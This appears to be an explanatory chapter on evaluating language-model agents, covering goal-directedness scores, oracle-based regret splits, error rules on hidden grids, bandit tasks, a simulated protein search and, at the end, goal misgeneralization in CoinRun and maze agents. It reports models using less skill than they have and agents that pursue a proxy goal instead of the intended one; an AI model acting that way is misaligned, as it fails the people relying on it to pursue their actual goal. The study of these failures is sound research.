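In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but every measurement has a typical error of 10%. To estimate $R_c$, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to determine a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

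With five blocks, a random tower averages 15 cm and the best possible tower 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measuring skill would let it average 17.3 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is $1.5/2.3 \approx 0.65$. Its regret is 1 cm, of which 0.2 cm is due to limited skill and 0.8 cm to skill it did not use.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models available in spring 2025. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers. No model was perfect in a task that required planning and building, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

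Long conversations can also make language models less accurate, so the researchers tested this by leading the Gemini models through the sub-tasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the whole task themselves, so length alone does not explain the loss. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

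The method assumes that the model understands how the sub-tasks fit together, and according to the logs it nearly always did. It also assumes that the model tries at least as hard on a short sub-task as on a long one. A low score doesn't show why the model held back. One possible reason is training that rewards short answers, which could discourage repeated measurement.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective, because the result depends on how the evaluator describes the goal. A mouse heading for cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. They accept that allowing for ability could in theory solve some of the problems they raise, such as the case of an agent that cannot reach its goal whatever it does. Their objection is weaker for the towers, where the prompt states the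 goal and the score measures how well the model pursues it. It applies more directly to the useless key. A model whose only goal is to reach the exit, but which is sometimes distracted, could behave identically in these mazes to one that also has a weak goal of collecting keys. Gradually lengthening the detour to the key would help distinguish them, since the second model should stop collecting the key once the detour becomes too long.

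## Hidden maps: failing to find information or failing to use it

GPT-OSS-20B could see the whole maze at every step, so each wrong move was a failure to use information it already had. When part of the map is hidden, an agent can also fail because it never found the information it needed, and a low reward doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

### The best policy for an agent that can't see the map

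Suppose a treasure that gives a reward of 1 is behind one of two identical doors, with equal probability. The agent can open a door immediately, which ends the episode, or first read a sign showing the right door, for a penalty of 0.1. A policy given the map goes straight to the treasure and gets 1. Without the map, an agent gets 0.5 on average by guessing and 0.9 by reading the sign first, so reading the sign is optimal.

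Reading the sign has a per-step loss of 0.1 when measured against the policy that knows the map, while a lucky guess has none. The agent's best action is therefore an error by this standard, and even the best possible agent has a regret of 0.1.

A fairer optimal policy is the best one among those that use only what they have observed so far. It maximizes the average reward over all the maps the agent might be in:

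$$\max_{\pi} \sum_m p(m)\, R_m(\pi),$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability of map $m$ and $R_m(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on that map. The answer depends on these probabilities. If the treasure were behind the left door 95% of the time, opening that door at once would earn 0.95 on average, and reading the sign would be a mistake.

An evaluator who wrote the map generator knows how likely each map is, but the agent may not. The optimal policy is also very hard to compute, because it must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to distinguish failing to find information from failing to use it without computing the optimal policy.

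### Splitting regret with an oracle

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and Bartelt, 2025) uses an exact solver as an oracle to calculate the most reward anyone could collect knowing only what the agent has seen so far. If the agent's reward is low and this maximum is low too, the agent hasn't found enough. If the maximum is much higher than the agent's reward, the agent isn't collecting what it has found.

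Let $R^*$ be the best possible return on the full map, $R^{\text{oracle}}$ the oracle's return, and $R$ the agent's. Subtracting and adding $R^{\text{oracle}}$ splits the regret in two:

$$R^* - R = \big(R^* - R^{\text{oracle}}\big) + \big(R^{\text{oracle}} - R\big).$$

The first bracket is the exploration gap and the second is the exploitation gap. The exploration gap is never negative, because the oracle follows the same rules as the agent and any route the oracle picks is also available to someone who knows the full map. The exploitation gap is never negative if the environment is deterministic and the oracle's information includes the episode being scored, because the oracle can then at least repeat the agent's route for the same reward. If rewards depended on chance, a lucky agent could beat the oracle's expected return, making the exploitation gap for that run negative.

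In a deterministic environment, the exploration gap also can't grow from one episode to the next, since the agent's record only gets longer. Regret can. In the following invented example, it doubles while the agent's knowledge improves:

| | Best possible | Oracle | Agent | Regret | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| After | 15 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 |

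At first, the agent collects everything it knows how to collect. Later it earns only 3, but by then it has seen enough to earn 12. An evaluator who looked only at regret would conclude that the agent had got worse.

The exploitation gap of 9 is ambiguous, though. The agent may have deliberately given up a route worth 9 to look for something better, which could be worthwhile if it has more episodes left. An agent that tried to collect the 12 and got lost would have the same gap. To distinguish the two cases, the evaluator could add a final episode and tell the agent that only the reward from that episode counts.

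### Searching rooms for treasure

Grams and colleagues tested 11 language models on grids of 4×4, 5×5 and 7×7 rooms connected by doors. The rooms contain balls worth between 1 and 10. An episode ends when the agent has collected three balls or used up its door moves, which are just enough to reach the farthest room. Each agent plays 20 episodes on the same map, starting from the same place each time, with the history of earlier episodes in its prompt. The researchers instructed the models in the prompt to explore and collect information that would help them earn more.

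The full version of the paper describes the oracle's task as an orienteering problem, in which a traveller with a limited travel budget chooses which rewards to visit. The maps are small enough to solve by brute force. When the language model Llama 3.3 replaced the exact solver, it couldn't reliably find the best route, so its returns were a poor measure of what the agents had discovered.

The table gives final-episode results for some of the models, as shares of the best possible return. The gaps don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

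| Agent | Regret | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Mistral Large | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Random moves | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o and o1-mini had almost the same regret for different reasons. GPT-4o lost most of its reward because it hadn't found the best balls. o1-mini had found nearly everything it needed but collected far less than it could have. It may have been following its instructions, which were to explore, rather than being unable to collect more.

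By the end, only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had statistically significantly smaller exploration gaps than random movement. The gaps for Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were slightly smaller than random movement's, but not significantly so. GPT-4o had covered 54% of the map by then, compared with 69% for random movement and 88% for o1-mini. But averaged over all 20 episodes, GPT-4o's exploration gap was 0.35, compared with 0.49 for random movement. GPT-4o apparently found good balls early and then discovered little more, while the random agent slowly caught up.

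This fits what Grams and colleagues saw in the runs, where models kept returning to areas that had given good results at the start. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a search for the highest point of a hidden landscape. The small model Qwen2.5-7B often settled on a local peak and spent most of its remaining tries near it.

The exploitation gap depends heavily on the goal the prompt sets. When the prompt told Mistral Large to explore and didn't mention the task, its exploration gap stayed about the same but its exploitation gap grew. When the prompt told it to exploit, the exploitation gap was minimal throughout. The exploration gap can also depend on the wording. Mistral 7B's exploration gap hardly changed, but Gemma 2 9B's ended at 0.60 under the original instruction and 0.26 when the prompt simply told it to look for new states, so its first result partly reflected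 how it interpreted the instruction.

The exploration gap is still a somewhat unfair measure, because $R^*$ is what an agent could achieve if it knew the whole map. Even a perfect searcher has a large gap after one episode. Random movement is a useful baseline, but it doesn't show how small the gap could have been. A simple program that always heads for the nearest unseen room would give a better idea of that.

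All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had smaller exploration gaps. All the models had their largest exploration gaps in a second set of environments, where the rooms formed a maze.

### Moves that no reasonable strategy would make

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) count as errors only moves that no reasonable strategy would make. They use no oracle and assume no single best path.

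The agent moves around a grid. In each cell it learns which directions are open and whether the cell contains a task. Some tasks have prerequisites, which form a directed acyclic graph, so no task depends on itself, even indirectly. Visiting a task completes it if its prerequisites are done; otherwise the agent has to come back later. A run succeeds if the agent completes the goal task within a hidden limit of three steps per open cell. The tasks have random four-character names, so a model can't guess their order from general knowledge.

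A task is pending when the agent has found it and has completed its prerequisites. An unvisited cell here means one that borders a visited cell and that the agent knows it can enter. Which of these exist determines what the agent should be doing:

| Case | Situation | Useful destinations | Errors count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No task is pending | Unvisited cells | Exploration |
| 2 | The goal is pending | The goal | Exploitation |
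| 3 | Only other tasks are pending, and no unvisited cells remain | Pending tasks | Exploitation |
| 4 | Only other tasks are pending, and unvisited cells remain | Pending tasks and unvisited cells | Both |

A move is an error if it neither enters a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This test alone misses some obvious failures. An agent halfway between two unvisited cells could walk back and forth forever without making an error, because every step would bring it closer to one of them.

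Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", which covers the moves since the agent last made progress by completing a pending task or entering an unvisited cell. The score is $S = c + e + n$:

- $c$ is the number of independent loops in the agent's path, calculated as the number of different passages used, minus the number of different cells visited, plus 1.
- $e$ counts the uses of each passage beyond the second.
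- $n$ counts the visits to each cell beyond the second.

When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises $S$ is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. The allowance of two uses per passage comes from graph theory, where an efficient explorer of an unknown maze never needs to use a passage more than twice, for example once going in and once coming out.

Take three visited cells in a row, with an unvisited cell beyond each end and no pending task. The agent starts in the middle and paces from side to side:

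| Move | Cell | Extra passage uses ($e$) | Extra cell visits ($n$) | Stale score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | Middle | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | Middle | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | Left | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |

The path contains no loops, so $c$ stays at 0. Every move passes the distance test, but the last four raise the stale score and count as exploration errors under case 1. The first three moves achieved nothing either, but the rule doesn't count them as errors. If the agent steps into an unvisited cell, the stale score returns to 0. An agent that explores the branches of a junction one after another therefore isn't penalized for passing through the junction many times.

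### Thirteen models on the hidden grids

Park's group divided each agent's exploration errors by the number of steps it took in cases 1 and 4, and its exploitation errors by the number it took in cases 2, 3 and 4. They tested 13 models on nine types of map with three random seeds each, so each model made 27 runs per prompt.

Models with lower exploration error succeeded more often. A linear fit of success against the logarithm of exploration error accounted for nearly all the variation in success between models ($R^2 = 0.947$), while the same kind of fit for exploitation error accounted for almost none ($R^2 = 0.006$).

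Much of this contrast comes from the structure of the task. As Park and colleagues point out, an agent has to find the relevant tasks before it can complete the goal, so persistent failures to explore directly limit success. Poor exploitation often only slows the agent down, and the step limit is generous. On one map, Claude Opus 4.6 finished in 102 steps and Claude Haiku 4.5, despite its detours, finished in 148, while the runs of two other models went on to step 228. One of the slower models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had found seven of the map's eight tasks by step 100 but still hadn't found the last by step 150.

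An agent that discovers little has few chances to misuse what it knows, so it can look efficient. The paper's project page gives this as a reason why exploitation error predicts success so poorly. The low correlation therefore doesn't mean exploitation is unimportant. An evaluator could test exploitation separately by giving every agent the full map and the location of every task at the start. A tighter step limit would also make wasted steps matter more.

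Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in every run but explored differently. They spent a similar share of their steps exploring in the first half of a run, but Gemini explored more in the second half. In one example, Opus walked to the goal through cells it had already visited, while Gemini took an equally long route through new ones. Neither choice is a mistake, but Gemini's habit would be more useful if there were more tasks to find.

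Park and colleagues also varied the maps to check whether the error rates change as they should. GPT-4.1 made more exploration errors on maps that demanded more exploration, but its exploitation errors didn't clearly rise with the demand for exploitation. They suspect this is because a few different early moves can lead the agent into quite different situations.

### What an exploration error does and doesn't explain

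In case 4, a wasted move counts as both kinds of error, because the agent could sensibly have explored or exploited and did neither. Suppose an agent spends 50 steps in case 1 and 50 in case 4, and makes 10 errors in each. Its exploration error is 20/100 and its exploitation error is 10/50, so both are 0.2, even though 10 of its errors are definitely failures of exploration and none is definitely a failure of exploitation. Reporting the shared errors as a third rate would make this difference visible. The paper's plots of individual runs already mark them separately.

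The shared errors can't dominate the results for all 13 models, or the two rates would be nearly the same and would predict success about equally well. But the shared errors make a single model's exploitation error hard to interpret.

Even a pure exploration error shows only what the agent should have been doing, not why it didn't. Park's group tested one possible cause by adding a summary to the prompt at each step, listing the visited cells, the unvisited cells the agent could reach, and the tasks that were ready to complete. A simple program compiled the summary from observations the model had already received, so it contained no new information.

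| Model | Summary | Successful runs | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 17 of 27 | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 25 of 27 | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 14 of 27 | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | 24 of 27 | 0.030 | 0.071 |

Both kinds of error fell sharply, which suggests that both came from the models' trouble keeping track of where they had been and what they had found. An engineer who saw only the high exploration error might have tried to make the agent explore more. GPT-4.1's success rate did rise from 63% to 80% with a prompt to prioritize exploration, but that is only about five more runs out of 27 and could be due to chance.

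General knowledge can also affect exploration. In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues replaced the random task names with steps in cooking pasta. GPT-4.1 made fewer exploration errors and succeeded in 9 of 20 runs, up from 3 with random names. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 5 of 20 either way, but with the pasta names it made more exploration errors and far fewer exploitation errors. Results on the symbolic grids may therefore not carry over to tasks where names give useful hints.

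### Choosing between the two methods

The oracle method requires more from the environment. The evaluator has to know every reward, record everything the agent has seen, and have a solver that can find the best route. The gaps are non-negative only if the environment is deterministic. But they are measured in reward and add up to the regret, so the evaluator can see how much reward the agent lost to each kind of failure.

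Park's method needs the map's layout, the state of the tasks and the agent's path, but not a solver that plans a whole run. It can point to individual moves in a single run. However, its error rates don't measure lost reward, and Park and colleagues caution against ranking agents by them alone, because each agent's path determines how often it faces each case.

Their method can also miss very inefficient exploration. Suppose a corridor has 20 visited cells, with unvisited cells beyond both ends. An agent that alternates between the ends, entering one new cell each time, always gets closer to an unvisited cell and never repeats a passage before making progress. The method therefore counts no errors, although the agent spends about 20 steps on each new cell. If the steps ran out before the agent found much, an oracle would show a large exploration gap. However, the oracle couldn't distinguish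 this agent from one that walked in circles and found equally little, while the stale score could.

Two details of Park's rule could lead to misleading counts. Entering an unvisited cell always counts as progress, so an agent can ignore a pending goal and keep entering new cells without those steps counting against it. The paper defines distance as the shortest route between two cells, without limiting it to passages the agent has seen. If the software measures this on the full map, the rule could count steps against an agent that follows the only route it knows, because it missed a hidden shortcut.

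The oracle is the better choice for small maps with varied rewards and repeated episodes, especially when the evaluator wants to know how much the agent would gain from exploring better. Park's method suits long single runs with one goal and many sensible ways to reach it. An evaluator can also apply the oracle's idea to a failed run by checking whether the agent had already found the goal and enough of its prerequisites. If it had, the agent failed to use that information in time.

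*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) separates the two skills more directly by giving models bandit tasks that each require only one of them.

Both ways of scoring hidden maps assume that a single visit reveals everything about a place. When measurements are noisy, going back can be the right choice. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory search in which each test of a candidate gives an imperfect reading, and the agent has to divide a fixed budget between new candidates and repeat tests. Three of the five models spent most of their budget on repeats. Another made the opposite mistake on a computer-generated set of candidates, trusting single readings. A rule that counts any third visit to the same place as an error would penalize the excessive repeats but reward the reliance on single readings. The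 models that repeated too much were running short of new candidates worth trying. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats and, on real protein data, helped two of them make much better final choices.

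## Repeated choices with known pay-offs

In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options. Each choice returns the option's average pay-off plus random noise. Choosing an option doesn't change its later pay-offs, so the agent doesn't need to learn a map or plan a route. It only has to decide when to try something new and when to stay with an option that has given high pay-offs. Because the evaluator sets the averages, they can calculate the per-step loss of each choice by subtracting the chosen option's average from the best average.

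*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options with average pay-offs of 75, 50 and 25. With no noise and ten choices, an agent that tries each option once and then stays with the best has a regret of 25 + 50 = 75, which is the pay-off it loses compared with choosing the best option every time. An agent that starts with the middle option and never tries another has a regret of 10 × 25 = 250. Staying with the worst option gives the maximum regret, 500. As shares of that maximum, the three regrets are 0.15, 0.5 and 1.

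As on the hidden maps, even a perfect learner usually has some regret, so researchers also compare agents against a good learning strategy, most often upper confidence bound (UCB).

### Why UCB is not the exact optimum

UCB gives every option a score and picks the highest. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, use the score

$$Q(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average reward from option $a$ so far, $N(a)$ is how often the agent has tried it, $t$ is the number of the current choice, and $C$ sets the strength of exploration. The second term is a bonus for options the agent knows little about. It is infinite for an untried option, so UCB begins by trying everything once.

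UCB has strong theoretical guarantees over long runs, but its formula doesn't account for how many choices are left. Suppose an agent is making the last of 50 choices, with $C = 0.5$. Option A has averaged 0.6 over 40 tries and option B has averaged 0.5 over nine. Their scores are 0.76 and 0.83, so UCB picks B. But the agent has no later choice in which to use what it learns, so it should pick A unless it has some other reason to expect more from B.

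Trying every option once at the start can also add too much regret. With 20 options whose averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best is about 0.95 and a typical one 0.5, so trying each once adds about 9 to the regret. Choosing at random for a whole run of 50 steps would give a regret of about 23. An agent that tries a few options and settles on a decent one can therefore beat UCB in a short run. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) call UCB optimal in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, but they found that two of their language models had lower regret than UCB with 20 options and 50 choices, which they attribute to the short run.

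Chen and colleagues compared UCB with a purely greedy strategy, which always picks the option with the highest average reward so far, on 64 five-option tasks. After 50 choices, both had earned an average of 0.91 per choice. But in a quarter of the runs, the greedy strategy never picked the best option between choice 50 and choice 300, compared with 3% for UCB. The average reward at choice 50 therefore didn't show how often the greedy strategy had stopped picking the best option for good. By the end, UCB was slightly ahead, at 1.04 per choice against 1.01.

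### Greediness, copying and unused reasoning

Schmied and colleagues studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from 2024 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. These models are far weaker than current ones, but the tests show how to separate three faults that can look alike.

Greediness means favouring the best option found so far over untried ones. The researchers measured coverage, the share of options a model had tried at least once, in 64 ten-option tasks with 50 choices each. When the models reasoned in writing, coverage averaged 40% for the 2B model and 65% for the two larger ones. Without written reasoning, it was about 25% for all three. Coverage stopped growing after about ten choices, even though the models had about 40 more choices in which to try the remaining options.

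Low coverage alone doesn't prove that lack of exploration caused the regret, so the researchers also made the models try every option once at the start. The 27B model's regret then fell almost to UCB's, showing that it could use the information well once it had it.

Frequency bias means repeating whatever action appears most often in the history, even if its reward is low. In an ordinary run, this is hard to distinguish from greediness, because a greedy agent keeps choosing the option that looks best, which then also becomes the most frequent. Schmied and colleagues therefore constructed the histories themselves. They took short runs of random choices, repeated the last action up to 100 times, and recorded the model's next choice. They counted a choice as copying only if the repeated option was not also the one that looked best. The 2B model copied 96% of the time, while the 27B model copied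 14% of the time and mostly made the greedy choice instead.

The third fault is a gap between knowing and doing, where a model works out the right action and then takes a different one. The researchers told the 27B model to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate each option's score and act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if the option with the highest calculated score was the true UCB choice, which was the case 87% of the time. They counted an action as greedy if it was not the UCB choice but had the highest score among the options already tried. In the paper's introduction, 64% of actions were greedy when the reasoning was correct, while the results section gives 58% greedy and 21% correct. Different denominators may partly explain the difference, since 58% of all actions would be 67% of those with correct reasoning.

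The paper's example of the gap suggests a narrower fault. The model wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green, which it had already pressed seven times, had the highest score, and pressed green. The action matched the model's conclusion, but the conclusion contradicted its own calculations. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that a knowing-doing gap was the main source of error in every strong system it tested, and traced the gap to several faults, including failing to combine facts and being distracted by irrelevant cues.

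The 64% also doesn't measure lost reward. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) argues that tests of this kind don't show what a correct inference was worth. In a 50-choice run, the greedy choice sometimes loses less reward than the UCB choice.

Models differ greatly in how much they struggle with working out the right answer versus acting on it. Qwen 2.5-7B mainly had trouble working out the answer. In a similar test with three options, *PaperGuide* (2026) found that it reasoned correctly only 13.7% of the time and acted on 41.6% of that correct reasoning.

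### Exploration and exploitation in separate tests

Harris and Slivkins test each skill alone, so they don't need a reference strategy. In their simplest exploitation test, the model reads a history of rewards from five options and names the one with the highest average. Since it makes only one choice, it has no reason to explore, and the right answer is known. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long histories and close averages, while GPT-5 mini answered every question correctly.

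In harder versions, the best option also depended on context, such as numbers on a screen. All the models did worse than linear regression, a standard way of fitting a straight-line relationship to data. One version favoured regression because the true relationship was linear, but regression also did better than the models in a text-based version with a non-linear relationship, where it found the best option only 70% of the time.

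To study exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked models to propose a few promising candidates from a huge set, then ran UCB on the proposals. With ten films chosen from 1,682, UCB earned about 735 over 1,000 rounds using Mistral-7B's proposals and about 672 using Qwen-2.5's, compared with 570 using random films. These results are compatible with those for Gemma 2, because the models used knowledge of films from their training to propose good candidates, while UCB decided when to try each one.

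*Failing to Explore* tests both skills together in three tasks with built-in traps. In the first, the agent searches for the highest point of a hidden landscape with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In the second, it explores a tree where the branches that start well soon stop improving and the best rewards lie at the ends of branches that start badly. In the third, it looks for true-or-false settings that satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible, but most of the score depends on getting four particular settings right at once. The table shows the best value found with 48 queries, as a share of the maximum.

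| | Landscape | Tree | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, four runs of 12 queries | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini, one run | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, four runs of 12 queries | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini with more reasoning, one run | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Simple script | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The scripts are only a few lines long. The landscape script spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and makes the rest near the best point found. It was written with knowledge of the narrow peak, which gave it some advantage. GPT-5 also ran at its minimal reasoning setting, though more reasoning didn't help GPT-5 mini.

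The four short runs are better evidence of a fault in how the models explore. Splitting the budget can't help an ideal agent, because a single run of 48 queries could include every query from the four short ones. Yet splitting it raised GPT-5's score on the tree from 0.63 to 0.94. In a single run, the model tended to stay with the branch it had chosen, and each fresh start gave it another chance to enter a good one.

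### A simulated laboratory

Karim and Keon's laboratory search, Wellocate, is close to a bandit task with 160,000 options. Each candidate is a string of four letters from a 20-letter alphabet, like a protein that varies at four positions. The agent has 15 rounds of four measurements and then nominates one candidate, which the environment scores on its true value. The noise in a reading has a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value, and about 15% of measurements fail. Only the best 7% of candidates work. If the agent orders any other candidate, the environment rejects it and the agent must choose a replacement. After three rejected replacements, the agent loses the measurement.

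Karim and Keon used one computer-generated set of values, called the grid, and two sets of real measurements from the proteins GB1 and PhoQ. They scrambled the letters of the protein data to stop models from answering from memory. In 11 of 20 runs with the original letters, Claude Opus 4.7 had named GB1's best measured variant in the first round.

The shortfall of the final pick has two parts, much like regret on hidden maps. Exploration loss is how far the best candidate the agent measured falls short of the best that exists. Selection loss is how far the final pick falls short of the best candidate measured. A simple script called the guessing rule serves as a comparison. On the grid, it repeats its current best candidate once per round and fills the other places with untried one-letter changes.

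| | Repeats (grid) | Exploration loss (grid) | Selection loss (grid) | Final pick (grid) | Final pick (GB1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 | 4.90 |
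| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 | 6.09 |

The best possible pick is worth 8.76 on both sets. On the grid, the values of the five models' final picks differ by at most 0.14, although their shares of repeats range from 14% to 94%. Opus, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek chose almost perfectly among the few candidates they had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as well as the guessing rule, but in 78% of its runs it nominated a candidate it had measured only once, and that reading may have been lucky.

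The right number of repeats depends on how close together the best candidates are. On the grid, the ten best are within about a third of a noise standard deviation of one another, so a single reading often ranks them wrongly. On GB1, the ten best are spread over about three noise standard deviations, and the best scripts hardly repeat at all. The guessing rule had an advantage because Karim and Keon set its number of repeats after seeing which number worked best.

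### Testing a cause by changing it

The models that repeated measurements most often also measured the fewest different candidates. This correlation is weak evidence about the cause, because each repeat takes a measurement that could have gone to a new candidate. A model might repeat because it can't find new candidates to try, or it might measure few candidates because it tends to repeat.

Karim and Keon tested three explanations for the excessive repeats, each of which predicted that a particular aid would reduce them. If the models were losing track of their results, a running summary should help. If they didn't know where to look, a note on how the values were built should help. If they were short of candidates worth trying, a list of ten untried ones should help. The table shows the change in the share of repeats on the grid, in percentage points.

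| | Summary of readings | Note on the values | List of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +4.4 | −4.7 | −18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.9 | −0.5 | −26.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −31.4 |

This is much stronger evidence than the correlation. Each comparison uses the same model and random seeds, with and without the aid, so differences between models can't explain the change. Two of the aids failed, so adding helpful text to the prompt isn't enough. On GB1, the list also reduced repeats in these three models. It changed repeats by at most four points in GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which didn't have the problem.

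A shortage of candidates probably doesn't fully explain the repeats. Even with the list, well over half of the three models' measurements were repeats. In a separate one-round test, the researchers made every new candidate valid and told the models that readings were exact, so repeating a measurement could not give new information. The models still used 24% to 56% of their measurements on repeats. The list also ranked the candidates using a simple model fitted to the agent's readings, so it did part of the search. Testing an unranked list of untried candidates would show how much the ranking contributed.

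Fewer repeats did not always lead to a better final pick. On GB1, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek measured only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per run without the list, and adding it raised the value of their final picks by more than three units. On the grid, the list helped both models find better candidates but made them worse at choosing among them, which cancelled most or all of the gain.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Karim and Keon tested the opposite diagnosis without calling the model again. They reconstructed its grid runs from the logs, replaced the last four measurements with repeats of its top three candidates, and used a fixed rule to make the final pick. This recovered about 23% of the selection loss, while the same rule applied to the original readings recovered almost none. The repeats therefore helped, but by the last round the model had dozens of candidates with a single reading, too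 many to check with four measurements.

### Newer models and misleading labels

Some newer models have no trouble with the simplest bandit tasks. Austin and colleagues gave three models options with noise-free pay-offs of 75, 50 and 25, and changed only their labels. The table shows regret as a share of the maximum.

| | Random labels | "Highest" pays most | "Lowest" pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
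| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

UCB, which ignores labels, scored 0.15. Trying "Highest" first is sensible, since labels are usually informative, but staying there without checking the others is a serious mistake, because checking them would take only two choices. Gemini did much better than the other two models, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation version with misleading product labels. The models explored much more when all the pay-offs were negative. They seem to have treated any positive reward as good enough, even when it was the worst available.

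GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, is the newest model in Karim and Keon's study. It did about as well as the guessing rule on both proteins but worse on the grid. It ran at its lowest reasoning setting and, like the other four models, without tools. More reasoning might not have helped. When Karim and Keon turned reasoning on for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeats fell by 7 to 12 points but the final picks got worse. The effect of tools depends on the task. In Harris and Slivkins's tests, the ability to run code made GPT-4 better than GPT-5.2 on a numerical problem, but GPT-4o with the same ability did worse than any other GPT-4o set-up on the text-based one.

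## Levels that separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Regret in a bandit task measures how well an agent chooses only if the agent is trying to get the rewards that the evaluator counts. The lamp-follower in the two-fork maze wasn't trying to reach the treasure, yet its regret is zero as long as the lamp hangs on the way there. More runs on similar levels can't show which goal it learned, so the evaluator needs a level where reaching the lamp and reaching the treasure require different actions.

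In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) study agents that keep their skills in a new environment but earn little reward because they act as if pursuing a different one. They call this goal misgeneralization. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible in the new environment.

A level can't separate a proxy goal from the true goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls such levels non-distinguishing. In one of the paper's tasks, a mouse has to find cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner of a maze, so going to the corner is a proxy goal that earns nearly the same reward as finding the cheese. Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing.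 Moving the cheese doesn't always change this, because if the cheese lies in the only passage to the corner, the mouse still picks it up on the way.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. They then placed the coin at random in new levels. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

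The researchers counted a failure as a lack of skill if the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level. They counted it as a wrong goal if the agent missed the coin but reached the end, since reaching the end showed that it could run, jump and avoid enemies. They measured skill failures on levels like those in training and wrong-goal failures on levels with moved coins, so the two rates come from different runs.

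An agent may also run past the coin because it fails to recognize the coin away from the wall. Its behaviour would look the same, and Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization too.

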